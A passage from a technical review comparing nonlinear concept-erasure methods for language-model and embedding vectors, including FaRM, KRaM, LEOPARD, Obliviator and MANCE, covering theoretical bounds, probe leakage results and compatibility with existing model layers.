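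The paper assumes that X has finitely many possible values and that no value occurs in more than one concept group. Perfect erasure is then possible whenever X has more possible values than the concept does. The paper gives a construction that reaches the bound when the groups' probabilities are the same up to reordering, and hypothesises that this condition is essential for reaching it. In this construction, the eraser maps each group one-to-one onto a shared set of outputs.

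Suppose instead that women have two equally likely vectors, while men have two with probabilities ¾ and ¼. After any one-to-one mapping, the outputs would still be evidence about gender. The eraser has to choose some outputs at random to make the probabilities the same for both genders, which loses additional information.

On synthetic three-dimensional data, the paper's eraser reached the bound when the groups matched. INLP and LEACE kept much of the original information but left the concept detectable. FaRM and KRaM hid the concept but squeezed the vectors into a small region. On GloVe, where the paper's eraser must estimate the distributions from samples, it leaked less about the concept than FaRM and KRaM and preserved a similar amount of the original information.

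The bound doesn't distinguish useful information from useless information, so even a one-bit loss can matter. For example, four equally likely vectors might represent a female nurse, a female surgeon, a male nurse and a male surgeon. One eraser gives both nurses the same output and both surgeons another. A second eraser gives one output to the female nurse and the male surgeon, and another to the female surgeon and the male nurse. Both erasers hide gender and keep exactly one bit, so both reach the bound, but the second makes profession impossible to predict.

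Perfect erasure also limits accuracy on a task associated with the concept. In the earlier example of a reversed TPR gap, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and the two groups are equally large. If the vectors are independent of gender, any classifier must label the same share q of both groups as nurses. It then misclassifies at least |0.8 − q| of the women and |0.2 − q| of the men. These shares add up to at least 0.6, so the overall error is at least 30% and accuracy can't exceed 70%, even if every job could be predicted perfectly from the original vectors.

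Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi suggest that this kind of association explains FaRM's loss of profession accuracy, but it can explain only part of the loss. Two-stage LEOPARD kept profession accuracy ten points higher than FaRM did, and the gender probe was also less accurate after LEOPARD than after FaRM. FaRM therefore lost more profession accuracy than its level of erasure required.

### Stronger probes and smaller edits

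Akbari and colleagues designed their eraser, Obliviator, to measure what a nonlinear classifier could recover from the eraser's output. It maps the edited vectors and the concept labels into kernel feature spaces and adds up the squared singular values of the cross-covariance between the two sets of features. With a suitable kernel, the true value is zero only if the edited vectors and the concept are independent. Each round has two steps:

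1. Train a network to lower this measure for the concept while keeping it high for the original vectors, the round's input and, if available, the task labels.
2. Among nonlinear features of the network's output, keep those that covary most with the things to be preserved and have no covariance with the concept. Use these as the input to the next round.

The second step applies the idea of Fair PCA to nonlinear features. Working in rounds also lets the user stop early and see how much task accuracy falls with each further reduction in leakage.

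Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with earlier erasers, including FaRM and KRaM. They trained several nonlinear probes after each method and reported the highest accuracy. On BERT vectors without task labels, the best earlier eraser left probes 12 points above guessing for dialect in the mention dataset, 9 points for dialect in the sentiment dataset and 8 points for gender in the biographies. Obliviator brought the probes close to guessing and kept higher task accuracy at every level of erasure.

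How well FaRM appears to remove gender from the biographies can depend heavily on the probe and the setup. Gender accuracy was about two points above the majority rate in FaRM's paper, five points in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, and at least eight in the tests by Akbari and colleagues. Differences in training may explain some of this variation, but a near-chance score for one small network does not guarantee that another probe will also score near chance.

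The loss of profession accuracy also depends on the model that supplied the vectors. FaRM and KRaM reduced profession accuracy almost to chance on vectors from GPT-2. Obliviator, when given task labels, removed gender from the vectors of a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the conflict between removing gender and preserving profession can come from how a model has entangled the two attributes, and not necessarily from a link between them in the world. The limit from the nurse example still applies, but it may be higher than the profession classifier's accuracy before erasure.

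*MANCE* restricts how vectors can move, unlike a network that can move them anywhere. It repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and uses the probe's gradient to find an edit that would weaken the probe's prediction. It keeps only the part of that edit along directions in which nearby natural vectors vary, and limits each step to a fraction of the distance to those neighbours. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and deletes up to two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most.

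The experiments covered 39 text settings, made up of 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each method had a budget for how many points of accuracy it could lose on a control task. Leakage is the average number of points by which a new neural probe beats the majority rate, and "at chance" counts the settings where the difference is at most half a point, out of those within the budget:

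| Eraser | Leakage, 1-point budget | At chance | Leakage, 5-point budget | At chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without the limit on directions | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

The difference between the last two rows supports restricting the edits. For gender, where the control task is profession, MANCE++ reached chance on 12 of 13 models within the five-point budget, and Obliviator on none. However, the paper's figures for Obliviator are inconsistent, since another table counts only 13 settings within these budgets instead of 39. *MANCE* didn't test FaRM or KRaM.

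The paper probably understates the leakage for two reasons. Its text probes had only 7,200 training examples, compared with 255,710 biographies in the R-LACE experiments. For iterative methods, it also selected the round with the lowest leakage on the test data, which favours methods that produce many candidate edits. The paper acknowledges that its results are measurements with a fixed type of probe, not a guarantee.

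### Using the vectors in an existing model

A nonlinear eraser's output may also be unsuitable for the layers that used the original vectors. The coding rates in FaRM and KRaM depend only on the lengths of the edited vectors and the angles between them. Swapping two coordinates in every output leaves the rates unchanged, so optimizing the rates doesn't ensure that a coordinate keeps its original meaning. A later layer must usually be retrained. When FaRM and KRaM are used without task labels, their task accuracies come from newly trained classifiers.

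Obliviator can change the number of coordinates, and its output then doesn't fit back into the model. MANCE keeps the original coordinates and makes small steps, but it took about eight minutes in a test on gender, compared with a few seconds for LEACE. LEOPARD's projection also keeps the original coordinates, but strong erasure on the biographies leaves only 150 of 768 dimensions, and a layer trained on all 768 may still need retraining.
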